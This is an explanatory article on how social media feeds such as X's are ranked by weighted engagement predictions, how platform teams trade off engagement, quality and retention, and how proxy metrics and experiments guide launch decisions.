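# Engagement metrics and competing team goals in social media feed ranking

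## How a feed is ranked and where its goals are set

A social media feed is the list of posts a user sees when opening an app such as Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn or X. Early feeds mostly showed the newest posts first. Most large platforms now use ranked feeds instead (Instagram and Twitter both switched in 2016). Software predicts how each user will react to each post and orders the posts largely by those predictions. The reactions are clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent viewing, which the industry calls engagement.

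Several teams inside the company depend on that one ordering, including those that work on ranking itself, bring in users, sell advertisements, and reduce abuse and falsehood. Each team is responsible for a different metric, and a change that raises one often lowers another. Some people who have built or studied feeds think ranking by engagement mostly gives users what they come back for. Others think engagement is a poor measure of what users want. Still others emphasise the organisation, and which team's metric takes priority when two conflict.

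### One request, from a few thousand posts to 35

X, formerly Twitter, is the best-documented case, because the company has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. When a user opens that feed, the software first gathers candidate posts, a few thousand according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code X released in August 2026. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the software searches for the rest among posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. According to the description X (2026) published with an earlier release in May, one neural network turns the user's history of likes, replies and other actions into a long list of numbers, and a second network does the same for every post. The posts whose numbers match the user's most closely become candidates.

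Next, filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user wrote or has already seen, subscriber-only posts the user has not paid for, and posts from anyone the user has blocked or muted. These filters are simple rules that don't use predictions.

Each remaining post then goes to Phoenix, a ranking model that X adapted from xAI's language model, Grok. Phoenix estimates the probability that the user will like, reply to, repost or report the post, among other actions. In *Ranking by Engagement*, an essay on industry practice, Tom Cunningham (2023) notes that the best predictors are often simple: how often the user has engaged with similar posts and how often other users have engaged with this one. A formula called the value function combines the probabilities into a single score.

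Phoenix scores every candidate separately, so a post's score does not depend on which other posts are in the batch. X can therefore store and reuse scores, and a user who refreshes within three minutes may get a feed drawn from the same scored pool. The drawback is that if a favourite author has posted eight times in one morning, all eight posts may score high, because each is scored without regard to the other seven.

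X corrects for this after scoring. According to JOPR, an author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, with each step halving the distance to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score, as do replies and reposts by accounts the user follows. X can also move one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers up to around fifteenth place, to give it a chance of being seen. The last step weighs score against similarity among roughly the top 150 posts to keep near-copies apart.

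The software keeps 50 posts to show 35, because some will later fail a separate set of rules on whether X may show a post at all. Posts from authors the user follows face 26 fewer checks. A spam filter tuned to catch nearly all spam will also catch legitimate posts, and X accepts that error more readily for strangers' posts than for followed authors' posts. X adds advertisements last.

### The value function

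The ranking goal is most visible in the formula that turns predictions into a score. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drew on a day-long workshop with staff from seven platforms, and they describe the typical core of a ranking algorithm as a linear combination of predictions:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will take a particular action on this post, and each w is a weight that sets how much that action counts. Facebook's 2018 points for "meaningful social interactions" are the best-known attempt to set these weights. Real ranking functions add hundreds of other terms, such as ones for the type of media, the tie between user and author, or a classifier's estimate that the post is spam.

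Suppose a friend's wedding photo and a provocative claim about local politics are competing for the top of one user's feed. A like has a weight of 1, a tap on "not interested" has a weight of −20, and the company is deciding what weight to give a reply.

| | Wedding photo | Provocative claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 30% | 8% |
| Chance of a reply | 2% | 6% |
| Chance of "not interested" | 0.2% | 0.6% |
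| Score if a reply counts 3 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Score if a reply counts 10 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

With a reply weight of 3, the photo scores 0.30 + 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.32 and the claim scores 0.08 + 0.18 − 0.12 = 0.14, so the photo comes first. With a reply weight of 10, the photo scores 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.46 and the claim scores 0.08 + 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.56, so the claim comes first. The order changes when the weight passes 7.5, even though the user, posts and predictions stay the same. Better machine learning would make the predictions more accurate, but it would not determine whether a reply should have a weight of 3 or 10.

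In any published set of weights, only the ratios affect the order of posts, since doubling every weight doubles every score. Each weight multiplies the probability of an action, not a count of actions. Users very rarely report posts, so the weight on a report has to be very large to change a score noticeably.

### X's weights, 2023 to 2026

Twitter first published its ranking code on 31 March 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan judged the ranking formula the most important part of the release and wrote that no major platform had published one before. Twitter changed the formula's weights so often that it stored them outside the code and had to publish them separately.

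The models behind the 2023 probabilities relied on hundreds of signals that engineers had designed by hand. In January 2026 X published a replacement, the Grok-based ranker. X says that it has eliminated every hand-engineered feature from the system, along with most rules of thumb, and that the model learns what is relevant from each user's record of engagement. The January and May descriptions list 15 predicted actions:

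- Eleven count in a post's favour: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking, clicking through to the author's profile, viewing a video, expanding a photo, sharing, dwelling on the post, and following the author.
- Four count against it: tapping "not interested", and blocking, muting or reporting the author or post.

*X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, from the newsletter helloai, counted 19 in the May code. The counts differ mostly because the code is more detailed. It splits sharing into three actions (the share button, a direct message, a copied link) and measures dwelling both as a yes or no and in milliseconds.

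Neither release included the numerical weights. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on advertising, also found no training data, trained model or advertising code in the January version. The May version added a small trained model and the code that places advertisements. Readers of the code could see that replies helped a post and reports hurt it, but not whether a reply counted for more than a repost. Researchers interviewed for Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) found the January release of little use for understanding how X works. Narayanan's reasoning supports their objection, since engagement rankers follow a well-known template and differ in how each company defines and weighs engagement.

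X published the weights on 13 August 2026 in a release that made the codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The table compares them with the 2023 weights, which come from Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. The 2026 figures are rounded and come from Social Media Today.

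| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author then answers | 75 | not listed |
| Share by copying the link | not listed | 20 |
| Share by direct message | not listed | 5 |
| Follow the author | not listed | 4 |
| "Not interested" (in 2023, any negative feedback) | −74 | −43 |
| Mute | not listed | −59 |
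| Block | not listed | −31 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

A reply counted 27 times as much as a like in 2023 and ten times as much in August 2026. That change is enough to reverse the order of the two invented posts. Under the 2023 weights, the provocative claim ranks above the wedding photo, with a score of 0.41 to the photo's 0.27. Under the August 2026 weights, the photo scores 0.16 and the claim 0.08.

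Human choices still shape the ranking after the move to Grok, which replaced the hand-built part of the prediction but left the weights as explicit settings. The August code also has other hand-set numbers, including the discount for strangers' posts and a bonus for friends. When two users follow each other, the weight on a predicted reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20. If the wedding photo comes from such a friend and the provocative claim from a stranger, the photo scores 0.46 and the claim 0.06.

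JOPR points out that the ranking formula uses the probability that a particular viewer will report the post, which is usually tiny, rather than a count of reports. Many people misread the August figures, dividing 234 by 0.5 and concluding that one report cancels 468 likes. Each report does not subtract 234 points, though coordinated reporting might still affect a post through moderation or through the data on which X trains the model.

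X now also ranks posts by predicted viewing time. In 2023, Narayanan saw no sign that Twitter ranked posts by whether a user would pause over them, and approved, arguing that people cannot help staring at trash they would never share. X now gives each predicted second of viewing a weight of 0.004, compared with 20 for a copied link. Ten predicted seconds add 0.04 to a post's score, as much as an 8% chance of a like, and nearly every post gets some viewing time. Taken at face value, these weights make viewing time a meaningful part of many scores, though its effect also depends on how X scales the predictions.

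The weights have continued to change. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Peter Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, found that the penalty for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by December, while the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty therefore fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to about 79, even though it grew in points. Mick also found new labels for posts that fish for replies, which would stop predicted replies from counting towards the score. He could not confirm that the labels were in effect because one switch for them is outside the public code. Outsiders can read the released code but cannot check that X's servers run it.

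### Six kinds of metric

Likes and replies are only one kind of metric. Cunningham and colleagues sort platform metrics into six kinds, which differ in whether they describe a user, a post, or a user's response to a post.

Engagement is an action a user takes on one item, such as a click, a like, a comment or time spent viewing. Retention is whether users keep coming back. Platforms usually measure it by daily or monthly active users, or by sessions.

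A quality score, such as one for spam, toxicity or clickbait, rates an item regardless of who sees it. Paid raters assign some of these scores, classifiers trained on human labels assign others, and some come from fixed rules. A post by a known spammer has the same spam score in every feed, but its predicted chance of a like varies by user.

Surveys are either item-level or user-level. Item-level surveys cover a single post, for example whether it was worth the user's time. User-level surveys cover the platform as a whole or the user's general attitudes.

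The sixth kind is the user control, a setting that affects what the user will see later, such as following, blocking, muting a word or asking to see less of something. A control can look the same as a survey question, and some platforms have used "see less" for both. But a platform puts survey questions to a random sample of users and posts, while controls record only the people who choose to use them. A small minority of users accounts for much of the use of controls, as it does for likes and comments, and people can game all three.

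The value function scores one post for one user, so it can use only numbers that the software can compute for a single post. Engagement and quality scores qualify. Item-level surveys also qualify once a model has learned from the few users who answered to predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys. Retention and user-level surveys do not qualify because they do not measure a user's reaction to any one post.

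### Four things that "maximise" can mean

In the scheme of Cunningham and colleagues, a company sets objectives at four levels. Critics often write that platforms maximise engagement, and companies often deny it, but both can be right if they are referring to different levels.

Companies set goals for a feed at four levels. The topline goal is an aggregate figure for the company or a team, such as daily active users or revenue. The holdout goal covers six to twelve months of a team's work and compares users who received the team's changes with a holdout group that did not. The launch metric determines whether a single change goes out to everyone, usually after an experiment of one or two weeks. The value function scores the posts in each feed, and the software orders them by score.

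Suppose the platform with the wedding photo has a topline goal of 2% more daily active users this year. As its part of that goal, the feed ranking team aims for users with its changes to be active 0.5% more than the holdout by the end of June. In March, an engineer on the team proposes raising the reply weight from 3 to 10. In a two-week experiment, replies rise 6% and posts viewed rise 1%, but the change in daily active users is too small to tell from chance. The launch metrics are up, so the team launches the change. The value function now ranks the provocative claim above the wedding photo, with scores of 0.56 and 0.46.

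Whether this platform maximises replies depends on which of its goals is considered. The launch decision came close to maximising them, and the value function maximises a sum in which replies now weigh heavily. The holdout and topline goals do not include replies, and the team may find in June that the change had no effect on either.

A company that wants retention would do better to set the weights for retention directly, and platforms do try. To do so, they would need to know how much seeing a given post adds to a user's long-term use of the platform. Cunningham calls this the post's retentiveness and stresses that nobody can observe it, only infer it from experiments. The industry has no agreed method for estimating the best weights. Cunningham and colleagues describe two, both unsatisfactory. Experiments give trustworthy answers, but each has to be large and long, so a company can test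 only a small part of the possible combinations. Records of ordinary use give more precise but biased estimates. For example, people who write many comments may return more often because they were already keen users, and no adjustment credibly removes that difference.

Cunningham holds that company leaders care about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement to get it, and that teams have short-run engagement targets mainly because engagement is easier to measure. His evidence is that most publicly traded platforms report active users each quarter, while he knows of none that reports total engagement. This is suggestive at best, since investors' interests need not determine which changes an engineer launches. He also concedes that many ranking changes move engagement and retention in the same direction, so an observer cannot easily tell which of the two led to a launch.

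### The teams and their numbers

Companies divide the work differently, but five groups usually have a stake in the feed.

The feed ranking team owns the value function and runs most of the experiments on it. It is measured on engagement and viewing time in the short run, and on activity compared with a holdout group over the half-year. The growth team is responsible for daily or monthly active users. It shares that goal with feed ranking but can also use other tools, such as notifications and suggestions of accounts to follow. The advertising team is responsible for revenue.

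The integrity team works to reduce harmful, false or abusive content. It usually measures prevalence, the share of all views that go to posts that break the platform's rules. The team succeeds when prevalence falls, even if nobody uses the app more as a result. Cunningham puts the typical cost of content moderation at around 5% of a platform's total spending, and argues that platforms pay it partly from a sense of duty and partly because offensive content causes trouble with advertisers, app stores, regulators and the press.

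The policy team, which deals with governments and often has a say in the content rules, handles much of that trouble. Of the five teams, its performance is the hardest to measure. A ranking change may lead to a minister's complaint or a hostile hearing, but these come months later and concern the whole company, so nobody can compare them between an experimental group and a control group.

The hypothetical change to the reply weight affects the five teams differently. The feed ranking team gets 6% more replies. The advertising team also gains if users view more posts and therefore see more advertisements. If provocative posts draw more abuse and the integrity team's classifiers catch it within the two weeks, prevalence rises and that team is worse off. The growth team sees no change it can distinguish from noise, and the experiment produces no result for the policy team.

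## How a gain on one metric is traded against a loss on another

To judge a change such as the higher reply weight, a company has to know how much of one metric it would lose for a given gain in another. Cunningham (2023), in *Thinking About Tradeoffs?*, models this tradeoff with simple geometry and applies the model to the posts in a feed, launch decisions and the division of staff between teams.

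### Why the frontier is an ellipse

For a given user, each candidate post has three values: predicted engagement, a quality score and a retention value, which Cunningham calls retentiveness. The model measures all three in standard deviations from the average candidate and assumes they are jointly normal, meaning that each value and any weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. The software gives each post a score, such as engagement plus half of quality, and the feed shows the highest-scoring posts, up to a fixed share of all candidates.

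Suppose the feed shows the top 10% of posts by score. The score is normally distributed whatever its weights, so these posts average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean score. On any single attribute, their average distance from the mean, in standard deviations, is 1.755 times that attribute's correlation with the score. If the score is engagement alone, and engagement and quality have a correlation of −0.3, the posts shown average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean on engagement and 0.53 below it on quality.

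Each choice of weights produces one such pair of averages. Cunningham proves that the pairs lie on an ellipse. If E and Q are the average engagement and quality of the posts shown, c is the correlation between the two attributes and k is 1.755, then

E² − 2cEQ + Q² = k²(1 − c²)

If engagement and quality are uncorrelated, the boundary of the achievable combinations is a circle. A positive correlation stretches the circle along the diagonal where both rise together, and a negative correlation stretches it along the other diagonal. The trade-off frontier is the arc between the point with the most engagement and the point with the most quality. A company whose results fall inside the arc could increase both by changing its ranking weights.

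When engagement and quality have a correlation of 0.9, ranking only on engagement gives 1.76 for engagement and 1.58 for quality, and ranking only on quality swaps the two numbers. Cunningham calls this a tight frontier, and two teams that disagree about the weights have almost nothing at stake. When the correlation is −0.3, ranking only on engagement gives 1.76 for engagement and −0.53 for quality, and ranking only on quality again swaps them. This frontier is loose, so the weights matter a great deal.

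Cunningham explains that more accurate predictions push the whole frontier outwards, because they vary more and the top 10% are further above the average. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions of survey answers about individual items had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers. Under the model, showing the top 10% of items by those predictions would improve the average answer by 0.35 standard deviations, and a correlation of 0.4 would double that gain.

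### What engagement and quality say about retention

A company that wants retention has to estimate it from the signals it can see. For two signals, the best estimate under joint normality is

expected retention = (a − bc)/(1 − c²) × engagement + (b − ac)/(1 − c²) × quality

Here a is the correlation between engagement and retention, b is the correlation between quality and retention, and c is the correlation between engagement and quality. The first bracket starts with a, which measures how well engagement predicts retention on its own, and subtracts bc, the part due to engagement's overlap with quality. The second bracket does the same for quality. Without these subtractions, information that the two signals share would count twice. The divisor, 1 − c², is the share of each signal's variance that the other does not explain. It is the same in both terms, so it affects the size of the estimate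 but not the order of posts.

This example uses a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = −0.3. The sizes are invented, but the signs match Cunningham's account of what platforms have found. The coefficient on engagement is 0.46/0.91, or 0.51, and the coefficient on quality is 0.32/0.91, or 0.35. A value function that maximises retention therefore gives quality about 0.7 times the weight of engagement. The table shows the average post in the feed under five scores.

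| Score | Engagement | Quality | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 1.76 | −0.53 | 0.70 |
| Engagement + 0.5 × quality | 1.53 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Engagement + 0.7 × quality | 1.34 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Engagement + quality | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.89 |
| Quality only | −0.53 | 1.76 | 0.35 |

Giving quality a weight of 0.5 reduces the engagement gain by 13% and raises the retention gain by 28%. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers engagement by almost as much again and adds only 0.02 to retention. A company that is unsure of the best weight therefore loses little by stopping at 0.5. A team judged on engagement would still prefer the first row, and a team judged only on quality would prefer the last.

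It can be worth giving quality a positive weight even if it has no correlation with retention. If b is zero, the coefficient on quality is 0.12/0.91, or 0.13. In this example, low quality raises engagement but does not affect retention, so part of every engagement score is misleading. Adding 0.3 × quality to the score cancels that part, and average retention rises from 0.70 to 0.74. If two headlines attract the same number of clicks but one needed exaggeration to get them, the other probably has more of what brings readers back. The weight on quality would stay positive until quality's correlation with retention fell to −0.12.

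Experiments give companies some evidence about the correlations with retention. If users with an engagement-ranked feed stay longer than users with an unranked one, a is positive. If a small weight on quality then raises retention further, b is greater than ac.

The correlation between engagement and quality can be misleading when it is measured only on posts that users saw. A low-quality post with low engagement never reaches the feed, so the low-quality posts that do appear are unusually engaging. If the two attributes are uncorrelated among the candidate posts and the software ranks on their sum, their correlation among the top 10% is about −0.71. An analyst who looked only at those posts would find a strong conflict between engagement and quality that the ranking had created.

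### Exchange rates and guardrails

The weights also set the rate at which engagement is traded for quality. When the score is engagement plus half of quality, a small gain in quality from the highest-scoring ranking reduces engagement by half as much. Near the engagement-only end of the frontier, raising quality loses almost no engagement, but each further gain loses more. The size of these losses depends on the posts available. How much engagement the company is willing to lose depends on its goals and can't be determined from data on posts.

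Cunningham (2023), in *Experiment Interpretation and Extrapolation*, recommends writing the company's preferences as exchange rates between percentage changes. A company might be indifferent between 1% more daily active users, 2% more time per daily user and 5% less bad content. Suppose a change to the feed raises time per user by 1% and the prevalence of bad content by 2%. Measured in daily active users, the gain is worth 0.5% and the loss 0.4%, so the company should launch the change. If a 3% cut in bad content were worth as much as 1% more users, the loss would be 0.67% and the company should drop the change. Teams bargain over the exchange rate because it can change the decision even when the experiment's results are the same.

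Some companies try to estimate exchange rates between metrics from data. *ForTune* (2024) describes a method at Spotify, where teams' metrics sometimes compete. The method estimates how large a gain in one metric makes up for a loss in another by comparing their effects on a third metric that the business cares about more. In one example, Spotify's researchers traded music listening against the discovery of new content by their effects on a measure close to user satisfaction. This makes the rate less arbitrary, as long as everyone accepts the third metric.

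Many teams don't set an exchange rate between metrics and instead try to raise engagement while keeping the prevalence of bad content below some limit. Well below the limit, the team can ignore extra bad content, but at the limit no gain in engagement is large enough to justify more of it. The same change could pass in February and fail in May because other launches have used up the margin in between. But a team may accept a change that breaks the limit if it expects a later one to make up the difference before the half-year ends.

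Cunningham thinks these sharp corners are mostly a feature of teams' formal goals. In his view, executives trade all the metrics against each other at roughly constant rates, and so does an engineer whose change is a small part of the team's total. Companies also tend to punish a narrow miss lightly. In the launch method from *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026), an experimenter protects a metric by giving it a very high weight relative to the others, without setting a separate limit. A large enough gain elsewhere could still outweigh a small loss in that metric, which a strict guardrail would forbid.

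### From weights to headcount

Cunningham applies the same geometry to launches. Each experiment affects two metrics, and the company chooses which changes to keep. If the effects are jointly normal with a mean of zero, and no change alters the effect of another, the best achievable combinations of the two metrics again form an ellipse. When most experiments that raise one metric also raise the other, the launch criteria hardly matter.

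He argues that frontiers become looser at each higher level of the company, because each level adds options to those below it and so widens the range of possible outcomes. An engineer setting weights takes the posts and the predictions as given. The people who decide launches can also replace a prediction model or a filter, team leaders can start different projects, and executives can move engineers between teams. Economists call this the Le Chatelier principle. A system responds more to a change when fewer of its parts are fixed.

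A hypothetical company has a ranking team and an integrity team with 20 engineers each. In half a year, the ranking team can add 4% to engagement and 1% to quality, or 3.6% and 1.6% if told to give quality more weight. The integrity team adds 0.5% to engagement and 4% to quality whatever its instructions. Changing the ranking team's goal therefore moves the company's total gains from 4.5% in engagement and 5% in quality to 4.1% and 5.6%. Moving ten engineers from ranking to integrity instead, at the same output per head, would change the totals to 2.75% and 6.5%. The company can trade more engagement for quality by moving engineers between teams than either team can by changing its own priorities.

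Cunningham concludes, without giving data, that when a company switches its main goal, most of the effect will come from moving people between products rather than from changing how each team works. The Le Chatelier principle supports the order of the levels but does not determine how far apart they are. Cunningham also writes that he drew the combined frontier of several teams but could not derive it. The weights may still matter a lot, because a correlation of −0.3 between engagement and quality is enough to make the lowest frontier loose.

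### Proxies for retention

All these choices depend on measured effects, and retention is especially hard to measure. Most users will open the app tomorrow, or won't, whatever the order of today's posts. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, gives the standard formula for the number of users an experiment needs in each of its two groups:

n = 2(z + 0.84)² × variance / effect²

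z is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance test, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Suppose half of all users are active on any given day and a ranking change raises that from 50% to 50.05%. The variance is 0.25, and an experiment using one day's data would need almost 16 million users in each group. Using data from more days would reduce that number, but detecting an effect half as large would still take four times as many users.

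The effect also takes time to appear. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Participants said that on social media, a ranking change takes around a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily active users. If the effect approaches its full size at a constant proportional rate, a two-week experiment would measure just over a quarter of it.

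Noise of this kind can bias launch decisions. One textbook rule is to launch a change if at least one metric shows a statistically significant improvement and none shows a statistically significant decline. Cunningham objects that this rule allows changes that harm noisy metrics. For example, a change that clearly raises clicks by 0.5% and appears to cut daily active users by 0.4%, with a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, would pass even at a company that values users far more than clicks.

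Companies therefore use proxy metrics, which respond quickly and tend to move in the same direction as the long-run goal. In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025), mostly Google researchers, tried to choose these proxies systematically. They collected about 300 experiments on a large recommendation system, each 30 days long, with daily active users as the goal. For each of 70 metrics, they calculated sensitivity and agreement. Sensitivity is the share of experiments in which the metric moved significantly. Agreement is the correlation, across experiments, between the short-run effect on the metric and the effect on daily active users in the last seven days.

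The more sensitive metrics agreed less with the goal. Short-run daily active users had the highest agreement and the lowest sensitivity. The researchers combined several metrics into weighted averages. Their preferred algorithm divides sensitivity into bands and searches each band for the weights with the highest agreement. The results form another trade-off frontier, on which every proxy is Pareto optimal, meaning it can't gain sensitivity without losing agreement. To pick one, the researchers counted how often a proxy detected a real movement in the goal, subtracted the times it moved in the wrong direction, and also used their judgement of the product.

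Zito and colleagues tested their choice of proxy on more than 500 later experiments. The proxy moved significantly 8.5 times as often as short-run daily active users. When the long-run goal moved, the proxy detected it 72% of the time, against about 40% for the short-run version of the goal. The proxy never moved significantly in the wrong direction in these experiments, and did so in under 1% of experiments in other analyses. Their "long run" ends at day 30, so on a social feed where effects take a month to reach half their size, an experiment of that length would miss the other half. They refit the proxy every five or six months and recommend checking it against a long-running holdout, which showed that some of their launches had done slight harm.

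Participants in the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues were less enthusiastic about elaborate proxies and often found it hard to improve on the short-run version of the goal. They mostly judged proxies by whether they led to the same decision as the long-run result. Simple proxies do well on that test. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. The participants thought reversals were rare but more common for changes to content quality. The trade-off between engagement and quality matters most for those changes, so a proxy that does very well on average may fail on them.

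Past experiments can also make a proxy seem to predict the goal better than it does. An experiment measures the proxy and the goal on the same users, so if one group happens to contain more enthusiastic people, both metrics will be higher in that group. Cunningham simulated 20 experiments in which the treatment did nothing and found that an apparent gain of 1 on one metric went with a gain of about 0.8 on the other. Randomly splitting each experiment's users and measuring the proxy on one half and the goal on the other removes this shared noise.

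Removing the shared noise can do harm when the data are poor. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, studied 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando, where only about 10% of the variation in measured effects on the long-run goal was real. In simulations based on those experiments, uncorrected data ranked two candidate proxies correctly 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the most aggressive correction. Metrics that were closely related to the goal across customers also tended to respond to changes in the same way as the goal, so the shared noise contained useful information. The opposite could hold on a social feed. People who click more may also return more, while a change that promotes clickbait raises clicks but drives people away.

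A company that can measure both the proxy and the goal can weigh both when deciding whether to launch a change. Chou used 15 experiments at Netflix to calculate how much weight to put on clicks, which are sensitive, and how much on plays, which matter more to the company. With fewer than about 2 million users per group, the best weight on clicks was 100%. It fell to 52% at 5 million and about 10% at 25 million. In Chou's simulations, relying on the proxy alone led to the approval of more changes that did nothing for the goal as experiments grew, because larger experiments detected smaller movements in the proxy.

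### Where the assumptions fail

The frontier's elliptical shape depends on the assumption of a normal distribution. Cunningham simulated several other distributions and found frontiers that were egg-shaped but close to ellipses. Chou's plot of real effects from Netflix is also roughly elliptical, and his main results held in a simulation with many more extreme values. This evidence is fair support for using the model on launches but weaker support for using it on posts, because Chou's data are effects of product changes and none of Cunningham's simulated distributions has the very heavy tails that popularity on social media often has.

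Heavy tails matter because feeds are very selective. X shows 35 posts out of a few thousand, about the top 1%. In the worked example, going from the top 10% to the top 1% by engagement raises average engagement from 1.76 to 2.67 and average retention from 0.70 to 1.07. With normal distributions, stricter selection always helps if the correlation is positive. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), the link between a measure and a goal weakens only slowly under strict selection if the gap between them is normally distributed. If the gap follows a power law, which makes very large gaps much more common, the correlation can turn negative at the top, and pushing the measure higher then damages the goal.

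*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the effect of maximising a measure depends heavily on where the large gaps between the measure and the goal occur. In one of its cases, the gap tends to be largest where the goal is lowest, and maximising the measure drives the goal towards zero. The equivalent in a feed would be a pool where engaging posts are usually worth seeing but the most engaging are scams and hoaxes. An overall correlation of 0.4 would not reveal this problem.

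The model also holds the number of posts fixed, which Cunningham admits is awkward when retention is one of the outcomes. Users who come back more often see more posts. Suppose the average candidate post has a 10% chance of engagement, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Ranking on engagement alone gives an engagement rate of 18.8% per post shown, and adding quality with a weight of one half gives 17.7%. If the feed that includes quality led users to view 6.4% more posts over the following year, total engagement would be the same under both. Cunningham suggests reading every outcome except retention as a short-run effect or as a rate per post viewed.

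Finally, the model adds up the effects of posts as if they were independent, but they aren't, which is why X discounts an author's second and third posts. Posts also affect people other than the viewer. If the viewer replies to a post, the reply may bring its recipient back to the app. An experiment on viewers misses most of that benefit, and Cunningham says this is why platforms will give up a little measured retention for more engagement.

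The correlations can also change once a company acts on them. One workshop participant gave the example of a team that finds users active on day 7 are usually still active on day 60. The team then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60.

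## The case that ranking by engagement serves users

Defenders of engagement ranking think users mostly come back for things they value, so a company that pursues retention will usually give them a good feed. Cunningham compares ranked feeds to bestseller lists and music charts. Attention is limited, and a random selection of everything available would waste it.

Executives from Meta and YouTube made this case to a Los Angeles jury in February 2026, after a 20-year-old woman sued their companies over features that she said had addicted her when she was young. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that people use something more when it is valuable to them (Huamani and Ortutay, *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*, 2026). He also said that something bad for users might increase their time on Instagram for a while, but that unhappy users would not keep using it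 (*Zuckerberg testifies in front of jury during social media addiction trial*, 2026). Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's vice president of engineering, denied that YouTube aims to maximise viewing time and said its aim was to give people value (The Star, *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction*, 2026).

The plaintiff's lawyer responded by citing Meta's own targets. In a 2016 email, Zuckerberg aimed to raise time spent on the company's apps by 12% over three years. "We changed that," he told the court, according to Good Morning America (2026). Later documents contained "milestones" for how long the average user would spend on Instagram each day: 40 minutes in 2023 and 46 by 2026. Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* quotes him calling time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable. Kelly Stonelake,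 a former Meta employee who is suing the company, disputes this account. She told Bansal (2026), in *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles*, that staff often framed growth goals as maximising engagement, daily opens and time spent. Even if Meta did pursue time spent for its own sake, it could still be right that time spent tracks value to users.

### Revealed preference

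Economists call the executives' reasoning revealed preference. If someone chose to spend the evening on a feed when they could have done something else, the feed was probably worth more to them than the alternatives. Cunningham reports that "hard-headed engineers" often go further, arguing that it is paternalistic for a company to rate the quality of posts because users have already shown what they prefer.

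These engineers also have reasons to distrust surveys. Opening an app every morning takes time, while answering a survey takes little effort, and the answer depends on the wording. Participants in the workshop run by Cunningham and colleagues often got different results when they asked "Does this post make you angry?" than when they asked whether it would make people angry. On five-point scales, they struggled to get answers other than four or five. A team that wants to demote some kind of post can also try questions until it finds an innocuous one whose answers support the demotion. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

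The argument is stronger for visits than for clicks. A user clicks before knowing what is behind the link, but someone opening an app for the hundredth time knows roughly what to expect.

Researchers found in 2022 that between 1% and 10% of Twitter users opted out of the algorithmic feed. This low rate is weak evidence that users prefer ranking, because most people leave settings alone and may not have made a choice. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of users turned on a setting that hides the number of likes on posts, but 35% left it on when Meta turned it on for them.

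### What happens when a company turns ranking off

Experiments provide better evidence, because the company assigns feeds at random. According to Cunningham, engagement-ranked feeds typically increase long-run daily activity by 1% to 9% and time on the platform by 10% to 99%, compared with chronological feeds. The published experiments he cites don't report daily active users, so outsiders can check his claim about time more easily than the one about retention. If his ranges are right, ranking affects how long people stay much more than whether they come back.

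In February 2018, a Facebook researcher almost entirely turned off feed ranking for 0.05% of users. The test became public through leaked documents and Kantrowitz's *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (2021). After ten days, time spent was down 3% and still falling at a roughly constant rate. Meaningful social interactions, the points-based metric Facebook made its main goal for the feed that year, fell by about 20%. Users also hid 50% more posts and saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow, according to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021).

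The same users spent more time scrolling through the feed to find something interesting, and saw more advertisements. Their total time could still have fallen if they watched fewer videos or read fewer comments, but neither Cunningham nor Techdirt gives a breakdown. The extra scrolling is a problem for using time as a proxy for value, since these users scrolled longer because the feed was worse.

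Few people inside Facebook doubted that ranking worked. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes an internal presentation from May 2018 titled "Is Ranking Good?" Its author wrote that even asking the question felt "slightly blasphemous", that the evidence in favour of ranking was "extensive, and nearly universal", and that use fell immediately wherever the company turned ranking off.

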